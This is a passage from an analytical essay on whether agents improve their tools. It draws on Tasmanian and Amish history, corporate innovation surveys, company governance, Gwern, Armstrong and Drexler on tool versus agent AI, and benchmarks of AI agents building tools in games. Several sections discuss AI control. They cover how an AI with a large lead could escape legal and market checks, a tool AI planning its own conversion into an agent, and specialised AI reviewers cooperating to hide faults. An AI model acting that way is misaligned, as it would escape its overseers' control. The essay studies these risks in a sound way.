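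Later that year, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that most of these studies had measured the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who shares information, and a small group that often meets its neighbours may share information with a very large number of people. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept or developed better techniques. Counting everyone who shares information is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because archaeologists can rarely tell who learned from whom. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so their reply doesn't deal with the bone points.

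Experiments haven't settled the matter either. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing designs from earlier participants. The designs improved over the generations when participants saw one person's design, but not when they saw two or four people's designs, perhaps because they had too much to remember. In a sample of 40 farming and herding societies, however, larger populations did have richer and more complex toolkits (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*).

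The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence that a society lost tools it badly needed. But both accounts count against the idea that people always improve their tools. If Henrich is right, people may be unable to keep a useful tool even when they want to, so having a reason to improve a tool isn't enough. That is compatible with the claim that better tools serve most goals. The islanders are an exception to that claim only if Read is right that people may have no good reason to make a more elaborate tool, even when they can.

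### Refusing a useful technology

Early European visitors wrote that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish and repeatedly refused it, though they readily accepted other things. Because these accounts are few and concern a food rather than a tool, they are weak evidence of how the islanders would have judged a fishing net.

The Old Order Amish, a Christian community in North America, are a clearer case. Their congregations generally forbid members to own cars but let them ride in a car that someone else drives. Many keep the telephone in a shed outside the house. Most don't connect their homes to the public electricity grid, but some workshops run their machines on compressed air from a diesel engine. The Amish know what a car can do, and one reason they refuse to own one is that cars make it easy for people to live and work far apart, and they want the congregation to stay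 close together.

Like the Luddite weavers, the Amish judge a technology by its effect on their own lives, not by its output. But they decide as a community, and they don't oppose better tools in general. Someone who converts an electric saw to run on compressed air, for example, is working to improve a tool within the community's rules.

Refusal is also easier for the Amish because other people haven't refused. An Amish family can hire a driver to get to a hospital, and the surrounding country defends them whether or not they have modern weapons. A society on its own might have to choose between adopting a rival's technology and being conquered. Some societies that refused won't have survived, so we should expect to see fewer such refusals than were tried.

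### How far this applies to other agents

We can't use the figure of less than 1 per cent to estimate how likely other kinds of agents are to use tools. Most animal genera are insects and other invertebrates, many of which can barely plan or hold objects. A software agent that can write programs doesn't need hands or raw materials such as sticks. The rooks and bonobos are more informative, because they could make tools but mostly didn't until someone put them in a situation where tools were useful and easy to try.

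Social learning also limits the comparison, because much of what people know about making a tool is lost when the last expert dies, whereas a program can be copied exactly. In Henrich's model, perfect copying makes both α and β zero. Tools then never get worse, even in a small population, but they also stop improving, because improvements in the model come from differences between copies. Software agents would therefore have to experiment on purpose to improve their tools. A thousand copies of the same agent might also try much the same things, and so contribute fewer new ideas than a thousand different people.

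A society isn't a single agent with a plan. Tasmania's toolkit was the result of what thousands of people learned, copied and stopped using, so it could shrink even if every one of them wanted a better spear.

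## What do for-profit companies show about tool-building?

A company comes closer than a society to being a single agent with a plan. Its board sets its aims, and its managers can order a new machine because they expect it to pay for itself. Companies also have an unusually clear reason to improve their tools, since a machine that does the same work for less money leaves more profit for the owners.

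A company is also a tool, which its owners use to make money, much as farmers use ploughs to grow wheat. Suppose someone opens a bakery to earn a living, and the bakery later buys a faster oven. The bakery is acting as an agent that improves its tools, but it is still a tool that its owner made. Because it can act, it may be harder to control than an oven.

### Is a company an agent?

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) argues that people worry about intelligent robots taking over but overlook corporations, the artificial creatures they already live with. Following a leading AI textbook, he defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, such as hands or motors. In his view, a corporation qualifies because it has goals,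 makes plans and uses its own resources to carry them out. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons partly through fixed procedures and partly by having a group of people check one person's proposal against the company's goals.

A tiny company is hard to tell apart from the person who runs it, but Kuipers argues that a large company can be a separate agent. His example is Apple, which forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. This could not have happened if Jobs and Apple had been the same agent. Kuipers acknowledges that Jobs lost a political struggle among managers, but he thinks such struggles are how a company makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does.

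The textbook definition is so broad that even a thermostat meets it. But large companies also choose actions for their expected results, and they keep doing so as people come and go.

Kuipers also says that companies have a survival drive. Those that fail to build up and protect their wealth tend to disappear, so most survivors do both. And because a company has no fixed lifespan, it can benefit from an investment for longer than any person can. But he says companies lack imagination. Apple needed Jobs to picture products that didn't exist yet. If he is right, a company with every reason to build a better tool may still have to wait for a person to think of one.

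Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay from a reference site on AI alignment, argues that companies are a poor model for AI systems far more intelligent than people. Companies do much better than individuals at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But extra people help much less when a single mind has to do the work. If a company the size of Microsoft had wanted to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. One person can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following.

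The essay finds companies especially uninterested in improving how they think. Very few, for example, have set up an internal prediction market, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, and the odds serve as a forecast. Perhaps this is because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. A company also can't redesign the brains that do most of its thinking. So it may replace its machines every few years but make decisions much as it always has. This suggests that an agent can pursue technological perfection without putting much effort into cognitive enhancement. That may change for companies as they give more of their thinking to AI systems, which they can retrain or replace.

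Arbital's objections mostly concern what a superintelligent system could do. They matter less to whether agents with roughly human abilities improve their tools when doing so would benefit them. Companies are useful for studying that question because governments survey them regularly.

### How many companies innovate?

The *Annual Business Survey* (2026) from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, covers about five million US companies. From 2021 to 2023, 23.3 per cent of them introduced a new or improved product or business process. Processes are the better guide to tool-building, because a company uses its processes itself but usually makes its products for others. Only 19.7 per cent of companies reported a new or improved process, so about four in five reported none in those three years.

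The shares rise with the size of the company (all figures are percentages):

| Employees | Product innovation | Process innovation | Either | Product new to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 20.6 | 4.1 |
| 10–19 | 12.9 | 23.3 | 27.1 | 5.2 |
| 100–249 | 12.5 | 28.1 | 30.9 | 4.1 |
| 1,000–4,999 | 19.2 | 32.0 | 36.2 | 8.7 |
| 25,000 or more | 28.6 | 45.0 | 50.6 | 16.4 |
| All companies | 11.4 | 19.7 | 23.3 | 4.6 |

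Large companies can spread the cost of an improvement over more output, just as a hundred copies of a software agent can share it in the investment model. They also have more departments where something might change. If anything, their figures look too low, since it is hard to believe that about half of the companies with 25,000 or more employees didn't improve a single process in three years. Respondents probably counted only changes that seemed important to them, in which case the survey misses many small improvements.

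How often companies innovate also depends on their industry. According to NCSES, 63 per cent of software publishers introduced an innovation, compared with 16.5 per cent of construction companies. Both want to make money, so the profit motive alone can't explain the difference. Software companies probably have more improvements they can make, and can sell each one many times.

European figures are higher, partly because they leave out the smallest companies. Eurostat's *Innovation profiles of enterprises* (2025) covers companies with at least ten employees in selected industries. From 2020 to 2022, 47 per cent of them introduced an innovation, and another 4 per cent worked on one without introducing it. The share among US companies of that size is about 28 per cent, but the European survey omits construction, shops and restaurants, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

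Eurostat also breaks down the companies that did nothing to innovate. One in five saw a need but held back, for reasons such as a lack of resources, risk or low expected returns. Another 29 per cent saw no need. The companies that held back fit the investment model, in which a better tool can be useful but not worth the resources and risk it requires. Those that saw no need are harder to interpret, because some may have had good enough tools while others may have overlooked something profitable, and the survey doesn't distinguish between them.

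Newer results from the same European survey, for 2022 to 2024, vary widely between countries. The share of innovative companies was 27.3 per cent in Spain (INE, *Community Innovation Survey in Enterprises*, 2025), 44.9 per cent in Ireland (CSO, *Innovation in Irish Enterprises 2024*) and 65 per cent in Estonia (Statistics Estonia, *The share of innovative enterprises in Estonia is growing*). The gaps may partly reflect differences in how companies understand the question.

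Fewer companies do research and development than innovate. Eurostat found that 24 per cent of companies did some, as did 56 per cent of those with 250 or more employees. In the United States, about 6 per cent did some from 2016 to 2018, according to NCSES's *Companies with new-to-the-business product innovation, by innovation R&D activity*, an older table that includes very small companies. Of the US companies that did research, 41.3 per cent introduced a product that was new to them but already on the market, compared with 5.1 per cent of the rest.

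These figures show that not every profit-seeking agent keeps developing better technology. They are consistent with the weaker claim that companies do so when they expect it to be profitable. Whether it is profitable depends on a company's rivals as well as on the technology.

### Why a profitable company may leave a better process alone

Suppose a company has a market to itself and will make a profit of 100 there over the next ten years. A new process would raise this to 130 but would cost 50 to develop. The company would spend 50 to gain 30, so it should keep its old process.

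If a newcomer could use the same process to take over the whole market, it would spend 50 to gain 130 and end up 80 ahead, because it has no existing profit to lose. For any development cost between 30 and 130, the newcomer has a reason to invest and the established company doesn't. Economists call this the *replacement effect*, after Kenneth Arrow's 1962 analysis, because much of the established company's new profit would only replace profit it already had.

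The established company wants as much profit as possible, and it earns more by leaving the better process undeveloped, so its choice is neither lazy nor irrational.

The threat of a newcomer can reverse this. If the company doesn't invest and loses the market, it will make nothing. If it develops the process first and keeps the newcomer out, it will make 80 after development costs. So it should invest if it thinks the chance of losing the market by not investing is above one in five. A secure company and a threatened one can therefore make opposite decisions even when they have the same goal, old process and opportunity.

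Competition can even lead to more development than the companies' owners would choose together. Suppose two newcomers have an equal chance of winning the market. Each expects to gain 65 on average from spending 50, so both invest. Together they spend 100 on a process that raises the market's total profit by only 30. Customers may benefit, but the owners as a group would have done better if neither newcomer had invested.

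But competition discourages investment when rivals can copy the result. Suppose a process costs 50 to develop and would save five companies 20 each, or 100 in total. If one company develops it and the other four copy it for free, the developer spends 50 to save 20. It may not even keep the 20, since rivals with the same lower costs will tend to undercut one another's prices. Each company would therefore rather wait for another to develop the process. A patent or a well-kept secret can solve this problem by letting the developer keep more of the gain, although fewer companies then use the process.

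Five copies of a software agent with a shared goal wouldn't need a patent, because each would count the others' savings as its own. They also wouldn't have to worry about a rival taking their market. They might therefore develop some tools that companies neglect and skip some that companies build only to stay ahead of one another.

Companies can also raise profits without any new technology, for example by buying a rival or lobbying for a favourable law. Kuipers adds the example of cutting wages, which can look like technical progress. Productivity is the value of what a company makes divided by the value of the materials and work that go into it, so cutting wages raises productivity even if nothing about the work has changed.

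### Do owners control the companies they use?

Owners seldom run a large company themselves. They rely on directors and managers, who have their own aims. Suppose a machine costs 50 and adds 15 to profits in each of the next ten years, so the owners gain 100. A manager who will retire in two years, and whose bonus depends on profits until then, sees a loss of 20 and may not buy it. Another manager may enjoy running the most modern factory in the industry and buy machines that never pay for themselves.

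Arbital makes a similar point about executives who pass up a gain for the company because they fear personal liability. The essay notes that companies sometimes act as if they want to survive, and sometimes as if their executives are lazy in the face of competition. So a company can pursue better technology more or less eagerly than its owners would like, depending on who runs it.

In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Supreme Court of Michigan held that a business corporation exists mainly for the profit of its stockholders. Directors may choose the means, but their discretion "does not extend to a change in the end itself". In 2010, a Delaware court applied similar reasoning to the founders of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, who had protected the company's culture at the expense of shareholder value. The court sided with eBay, a shareholder, on this point.

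Kuipers, who discusses both cases, thinks directors have more freedom than this suggests. Courts normally presume that directors are acting in the company's best interests. Directors can also consider employees, customers or the environment, as long as they can justify this by the owners' long-term interests. A rule that fixes an agent's goal can therefore still leave the agent many choices about how to act.

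The law also limits how far a board can go to keep a company independent. When an unwelcome buyer appears, the board may adopt a "poison pill", a scheme that makes the takeover much more expensive. Under a 1985 Delaware decision, the board must show that the takeover is a threat and that its response is reasonable. Under a 1986 decision, once a sale is inevitable, the board must get the highest price for the shareholders and may no longer protect the company for its own sake. People who want to be able to switch off an AI system would like it to follow a similar rule.

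Companies can also harm people while doing what their owners want. Arbital mentions tobacco companies, and Kuipers describes companies that treat legal penalties as a business expense. He argues that a company has no conscience because it can't feel shame or guilt, although the people in it can. In these cases the tool is still under its owners' control, so giving them more control wouldn't help the people it harms.

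### Which checks would carry over to an AI agent?

The law restrains companies largely through the people who run them. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company might benefit, but the people who arranged the killing would take most of the legal risk and get only some of the reward. An AI agent can't go to prison, but the law can punish its developer or the company using it. The law can therefore restrain the agent indirectly, but only if those people can see what the agent is doing and stop it.

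Markets restrain a company because it needs customers and suppliers, who can usually go elsewhere. The same would be true of an AI agent that had to earn money or pay for computing power. A company also faces other companies and governments at least as capable as it is. Arbital argues that an advanced AI system might not, because it could think much faster than people, improve its own algorithms and run more copies of itself instead of hiring. A two-month lead over the nearest rival could then become decisive. An agent that could take what it needed would not have to trade for it. This check therefore applies to today's AI agents and to future ones with serious rivals, but perhaps not to one with a very large lead.

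Human staff are the check that an AI agent is most likely to lack. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and most companies can do very little without them. Even at a tobacco company, according to Arbital, people might object to a plan that would turn them all into paperclips. Copies of an AI agent might not object to one another's plans, because they would have the same goals. Developers can train AI systems to refuse harmful orders and set other systems to monitor them, but they have to build these safeguards deliberately, whereas a company gets employees with consciences just by hiring people. A company could lose this protection if it became like the financial company Kuipers imagines, which has no human workers or even shareholders.

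### What AI companies are spending

The largest technology companies are investing heavily in AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 per cent more than a year before. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

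Much of the money pays for data centres, which is partly what Bostrom calls resource acquisition. But it also pays for newer chips and for the computing power companies need to develop better AI systems.

Google's position resembles that of the established company in Arrow's example. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that investors feared AI would be "cannibalizing the franchise", meaning Google's search business. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter to 12 per cent in the third. Without rivals, Google might have reason to go slowly with a technology that could replace its main product. But its parent company, Alphabet, made $51.4 billion in capital investments in the third quarter. We would expect this if Google thought other companies would offer AI answers whether or not it did. The spending isn't conclusive evidence,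 because Google also rents out computing power, and revenue from that business more than doubled.

Shareholders can be a weak check on a company's spending in the short run. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its capital spending, swung from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Its shares fell by about 7 per cent after it announced its third-quarter results, which also missed analysts' forecasts for earnings and revenue, but it kept its plan to spend $220 billion. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes the cut to suppliers delivering computing capacity late.

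### Why people turn AI tools into agents

Writers on AI often use "tool" in a narrower sense than the one used so far. A *tool AI* gives people information or advice and leaves them to act on it, as a route planner does, while an *agent AI* acts by itself. Some people have proposed building only tool AIs because they would be safer. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that this arrangement wouldn't last. The "want" in the title is mostly a figure of speech, because the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from users and companies.

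Part of the argument is about speed. If a person's approval takes up half the time for each trade, better software can never make trading more than twice as fast. The delay also matters more as the software improves. If a program takes nine seconds to decide and a person takes one second to approve the decision, the person accounts for a tenth of the total time. If the program becomes ten times faster, the person accounts for more than half, so the company has much more to gain by removing them.

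People can also become the weaker part of the team. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play on the same side. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later, the programs suggested moves and people chose between them. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

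Gwern also argues that acting makes AI systems more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and what to try next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which let it explore positions not found in those games, and improved from professional to superhuman level.

A more general argument is that an agent AI should never do worse than a tool AI, since it can always limit itself to giving advice. Gwern adds that it must be able to learn when acting doesn't help. This argument is about what a system can do, but a user also has to consider what it might do by mistake, such as booking the wrong flight. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

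The market for coding agents supports the economic half of this argument. Companies now sell agents such as Claude Code, and customers use them because they would rather have working code than advice on how to write it.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong gives a different reason. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, which include the AI itself. For almost any goal, Armstrong argues, the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal". This might not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that has this result as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the AI so often that they end up carrying out its decisions.

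One commenter objected that a tool AI told to do something limited and then stop wouldn't create an agent, because the agent wouldn't stop. Someone replied that the tool could suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, even if the plan would turn it into an agent. Another reader asked how to keep people from adding a little more agency each time it seemed like a good idea.

Armstrong's argument applies only to a system that considers plans involving changes to itself. A route planner chooses between roads, so it will never propose a larger role for itself. If another system did, someone would still have to carry out the plan. Gwern's argument helps explain why people might agree to do so, and it applies even if the system never suggests the change.

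### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) doubts that competition favours a single all-purpose agent. People value AI systems for particular services, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no service requires every ability. A collection of specialised systems could offer every service, including developing new ones. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*.

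AI technology could then keep improving without any system that improves itself. One system might propose a design, another test it and a third look for faults, while the resulting product has no part in developing its replacement. Agents would still exist, but as products with limited tasks. Drexler considers the incentives for building a general agent that modifies itself "surprisingly weak", because people could get the same services without one.

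Separating a product's development from its use is a good answer to the AlphaGo example, because a developer can let a system learn by acting in a simulation and then sell a product that only gives advice. In response to the argument about speed, Drexler also says that some tasks need very fast responses, but people could still make the larger decisions at their own pace, with advice from AI systems. They could guide and monitor AI research without having to approve every step.

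The arrangement would also replace some of the checks that human staff provide. Companies often ask independent reviewers to look for faults in a design, and specialised AI systems could do the same for one another. This would work only if the reviewers didn't share the faults or cooperate to hide them. Drexler argues that developers could prevent both by keeping the systems diverse.

Fewer than one in twenty US companies introduced a product that was new to its market between 2021 and 2023, but technology also improved for many of the others because they could buy or copy what those few made. An economy can therefore develop better tools even if most of its members don't, and without anyone aiming to improve technology in general.

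Drexler doesn't claim that this would be safe. Comprehensive services would include building dangerous agents, and criminals could use the services too. Agent-like behaviour might also emerge from interactions among many services. Drexler expects that someone will probably build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to.

Companies also pose a difficulty for Drexler's assumption that customers want particular services, because the owner of a company often wants money and doesn't much mind which service produces it. Specialised AI systems could do the accounts, write the advertisements and design the products, but someone would still have to decide which business to be in and what to do next. An agent that made those decisions too would save the owner the trouble, which is also why owners hire managers.

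## Do today's AI agents build better tools without being told to?

It is hard to tell whether today's AI agents build better tools on their own initiative, because when one of them builds a tool, a person has usually asked for it or programmed the agent to build tools routinely.

### Programmed in, requested or chosen

Developers can *program in* tool-building by giving an agent a routine for making or revising tools that it follows on every task. A user can *request* a tool, as Weis did when he had Claude adapt the factoring software. Or an agent can *choose* to make a tool because it will help with something else the user wants. Only tool-building that the agent chooses is direct evidence about Bostrom's thesis, which predicts that agents will pursue better tools because of their goals. We can still learn from the other cases whether agents can build good tools and whether those tools help.

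Two well-known older systems fall on different sides of this line. In 2019, OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The agents chose these tools in the sense that training favoured whatever helped them win, but the researchers supplied the boxes and ramps, and the agents had no way to make better ones. Voyager, a 2023 agent that used the language model GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft, made its own tools by writing short programs for jobs such as crafting a pickaxe and saving the ones that worked. However, the researchers had designed both the library that stored these programs and the routine for filling it, so this tool-building was programmed in.

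Most research on "self-improving" AI resembles Voyager in this respect. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) defines self-improvement as a learning loop that runs without continuous human supervision once people have set it up. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) sorts the methods by whether they change the model itself or the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. It also describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that this would raise its expected utility. The Gödel machine is close to Omohundro's rational system, except that Schmidhuber wrote the search for improvements into the design instead of predicting that the machine would develop it on its own.

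When people ask for better tools, current models can be very good at making them. In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 models played a puzzle game about programming a dozen tiny processors and were told to keep improving their solutions. Human players had been refining theirs for a decade on a public leaderboard, which the models couldn't see. With between 10 and 45 minutes for each puzzle, the models found 133 new best trade-offs between speed and size across 18 of the 55 puzzles, and set three outright speed records. Within days, human players had adopted these programs and improved on most of them.

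A request can also leave an agent many choices about how to improve the tool. McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, gave each model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it ran against the strongest opponents during that hour. The top model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs that won only 7 per cent of their games against three of the best programs written by people.

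### Research in Factorio

In the video game Factorio, agents face a choice much like the one in the investment model. Players start by mining and crafting by hand, then build machines and connect them so that they run unattended. They can also build laboratories to research better machines, but this uses products and time that could have gone into the existing factory.

Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, had six language models play Factorio by writing short Python programs. In the open-ended version, the models were told to build the largest possible factory. Each model had eight runs of up to 5,000 steps (one program per step), and its score was based on the value of everything it produced. A factory is a tool, so the models were building one on request, but they could choose whether to invest in research.

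Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently built better tools without being told to, according to the results, although GPT-4o also invested heavily according to the paper's introduction. At around step 3,000, Claude began using electric mining drills that its research had unlocked, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Its final median score was 293,206, compared with 54,998 for Llama 3.3 70B.

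This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how much the drills helped. The score counts everything a factory has made, so it would probably have kept rising with the old drills. Measuring the drills' effect would have required restarting the same factories from step 3,000, some with the new drills and some without. Research also can't account for all of Claude's lead over the other models, because Claude also came first in a separate set of 24 tasks in which every technology was available from the start.

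It is also unclear why Claude did the research. It may have worked out that better machines would lead to a larger factory, or it may have copied what people do, since players have written a great deal about Factorio and nearly all of them do research. Every model also received a guide with code examples of common patterns, so Claude's choice was less spontaneous than it looks, though the guide can't explain why Claude differed from the others.

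Most of the models planned poorly. Gemini 2.0, for example, once spent about 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests by hand. Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 had both built simple automatic production lines in the separate tasks, but they rarely tried to build factories in the open-ended game. Hopkins and colleagues propose using the game to study instrumental convergence, and it suits that purpose. But all six models are long out of date, so these results are mainly useful as an example of how to run such a test.

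### Newer models and other games

A *self-made tool* is a tool, program or stored procedure that an AI agent wrote and can reuse. Agents in the Factorio tests could easily make one by defining a helper function, a short program they could call later instead of writing out the same steps again. The *Factorio Learning Environment* website reports that the strongest models of September 2025 rarely did this. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro took this approach, and it came third, behind the Claude and GPT models.

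These models must have been able to write functions, since they wrote programs at every step. But with only 64 steps per attempt, they may have had too few chances to reuse a function to make writing one worthwhile. Many also met their fixed production target without a fully automatic system, by carrying materials by hand and storing them in chests. They had no reason to build such a system if working by hand was enough. According to the website, higher targets would force agents to automate properly.

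A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished the game by launching a rocket after 13.5 hours of game time (Madden, 2026, *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio*). Players must research a launch silo before they can launch a rocket, so research was an indispensable means in Kant's sense. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether Sol would improve its technology when it didn't have to.

Sol's transport system is more informative. Late in the game, Sol failed to connect some parts of the factory, so it kept carrying supplies between them itself. Madden thought the launch succeeded only because of this manual work. Sol had a long task ahead of it and a better tool would have saved a lot of work, but it carried supplies by hand, apparently because it couldn't get the better tool to work. Sol, the newer model, still improved considerably on GPT-5.5, which had failed to use conveyor belts at all in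 earlier attempts.

Four Google DeepMind agents wrote 2,783 programs while beating Minecraft in 27 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. But if these agents act by writing code, as Voyager did, the total may include many programs that they ran once and discarded. To count this as chosen tool-building, we would need to know how many programs the agents reused and whether they were told to write any.

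Some of the tools agents make are organisations and written rules. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in a Minecraft world with the single goal "Build a thriving civilization." They could message one another and share files. They cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point in the first 90 seconds. The agent listed first in the directory became their leader and wrote a plan for the settlement. The agents then created a ration ledger, written rules and permits, and appointed operators.

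Nobody had asked for a ledger, so this is a fairly good example of agents choosing to make tools. But the word "civilization" may have made them think of government, and their tools didn't solve their main problem. A ledger could help them share food but not produce more of it, and they spent the run in crowded shelters with too little to eat.

Agents can also win while delaying better technology. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow ran 171 matches of StarCraft: Brood War between AI agents. Players can research better weapons and build more advanced units, but doing so leaves them with a smaller army in the meantime. Anthropic's Claude Fable usually built up its economy and worked toward advanced units. OpenAI's Codex agents tended to delay technology and often sent a single worker to harass the other base early on, which worked because their opponents spent dozens of seconds deciding how to respond.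 Codex Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest setting, while Fable won 15 of 18.

Swerdlow judged that none of the agents played above beginner level, so we can't conclude that research is a poor strategy in StarCraft. Research wasn't necessary against these opponents. An agent that expects to win quickly also has little time to benefit from better weapons.

The Codex agents did make another kind of tool. They often created separate subagents to run the economy, produce units and command the army, similar to the proxy agents Omohundro imagined. The subagents hardly communicated, so the one commanding the army kept sending new soldiers into battle one at a time while the others were planning a larger army. They coordinated much better when Swerdlow helped direct them.

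### Do self-made tools help?

If self-made tools often disappoint, agents may be right not to make many. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Tool Illusion* with agents that use websites. These agents normally click and type one step at a time, but a tool lets them do a longer job, such as running a search, with a single command. The main test, WebArena, has tasks on working copies of five kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a map, and a script checks whether the agent has completed each task.

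Lou and colleagues compared three existing systems, each with its own set of tools. People wrote the tools for the first system, GPT-4o wrote them for the second, and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, wrote them for the third. Five models then did the tasks with and without the tools.

The human-made tools helped every model. They raised GPT-5's success rate from 36.5 to 49.9 per cent and GPT-5-mini's from 19.3 to 38.9 per cent. But GPT-5 did slightly worse with tools written by weaker models than with no tools. Its success rate fell from 39.2 to 37.4 per cent with GPT-4o's tools and from 52.9 to 50.9 per cent with GPT-5-mini's.

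The researchers then had different models write the tools. Because this was expensive, they did it for only two sites, a shop's administration pages and a forum. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed:

| Who wrote the tools | GPT-5, shop admin | GPT-5-mini, shop admin | GPT-5-nano, shop admin | GPT-5, forum | GPT-5-mini, forum | GPT-5-nano, forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
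| No tools | 43.4 | 25.3 | 9.9 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 28.6 | 12.1 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 | 29.7 | 16.5 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 44.5 | 31.3 | 17.6 | 48.2 | 43.0 | 29.8 |

With its own tools, GPT-5 completed two more tasks out of 182 on the administration pages and about one more on the forum. Each gain is about one percentage point and could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini's own tools helped it on one site and hurt it on the other. GPT-5-nano, the weakest of the three, did better with every set of tools.

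Lou and colleagues call this *capability distillation*. A tool written by a strong model passes some of that model's ability on to a weaker one, but a model that writes a tool for itself already has whatever ability the tool contains. This explanation makes sense for tasks like these, though a self-made tool may still save its maker work, which a success rate doesn't measure. Lou and colleagues found that tools can also add work, since an agent has to read through a large collection to find the right one, and poor tools lead to extra actions. Many of GPT-4o's tools were so specific that agents never used them. An agent is much more likely to need a general search tool than one that finds a product and marks it as on sale.

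These results don't settle whether people make better tools than GPT-5. The human-made tools sent requests directly to a site's underlying software, while the models' tools mostly automated what an agent could do in the browser. The systems also presented web pages differently. With no tools, GPT-5 completed 52.9 per cent of the tasks in the system built around GPT-5-mini's tools, more than it completed with the human-made tools in the other system. Some of the 13-point gain from human-made tools may therefore have come from making up for a less helpful view of the page.

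The routine that produced the models' tools was programmed in, so this study doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have made any by itself. The results do suggest that GPT-5 would have lost little on these tasks without making them. But GPT-5's tools raised GPT-5-nano's success rate on the forum from 17.5 to 29.8 per cent, so an agent that can hand work to many cheaper, weaker models could have a good reason to write tools that it doesn't need itself.

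### Skills that fit only the practice tasks

An agent that makes tools for future use also has to judge what will be useful. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested how well this judgment holds up for *skills*, which are procedures, checklists or pieces of code that an agent loads before it starts a task. In a self-evolving method, the agent practises on training tasks over several rounds, and the method uses the agent's failures in each round to rewrite the skill.

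Piao and colleagues ran five of these methods, along with a simpler one in which the model writes a skill once and never changes it. They used six sets of tasks, including editing spreadsheets and fixing bugs, which gave them 36 final skills. Every method used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and had at most 20 rounds of practice. They then froze the skills and tested them on new tasks of the same kind.

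They measured each skill's gain as the difference between the agent's success rate with the skill and without it, first on the training tasks and then on the new ones. What they call retention is

gain on new tasks − gain on training tasks.

A skill with zero or positive retention has kept its whole gain. Both gains are measured against the same agent without a skill, so harder new tasks alone don't lower its retention.

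Of the 36 skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Only five of those kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Ten of the 36 made the agent do worse on new tasks than it did with no skill.

Keeping the whole gain is a demanding standard, and 18 of the 21 skills still helped. Some decline is also likely whenever researchers select skills that did well in practice, because a few will have been lucky. But when Piao and colleagues read the skills, they found a pattern that luck doesn't explain: the ones that carried over badly often turned the solution to one problem into a rule for every problem.

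In one run, for example, choosing between two edits by training score would have meant picking the one that did worse on new tasks. The first of these edits added general checks, such as verifying that all the required files were there. It raised the training score by 2.5 points and the score on new tasks by 10. The later edit changed the instructions to require a summary file every time, instead of only when a task required one. It raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the score on new tasks by 5.

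Reading the edits wouldn't have helped much either. A language model that judged finished skills just by reading them agreed with the test results in 86 per cent of pairs, but it was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit, and it predicted that both of these edits would do harm. To improve its tools reliably, an agent therefore has to spend time testing each change on tasks it hasn't practised on.

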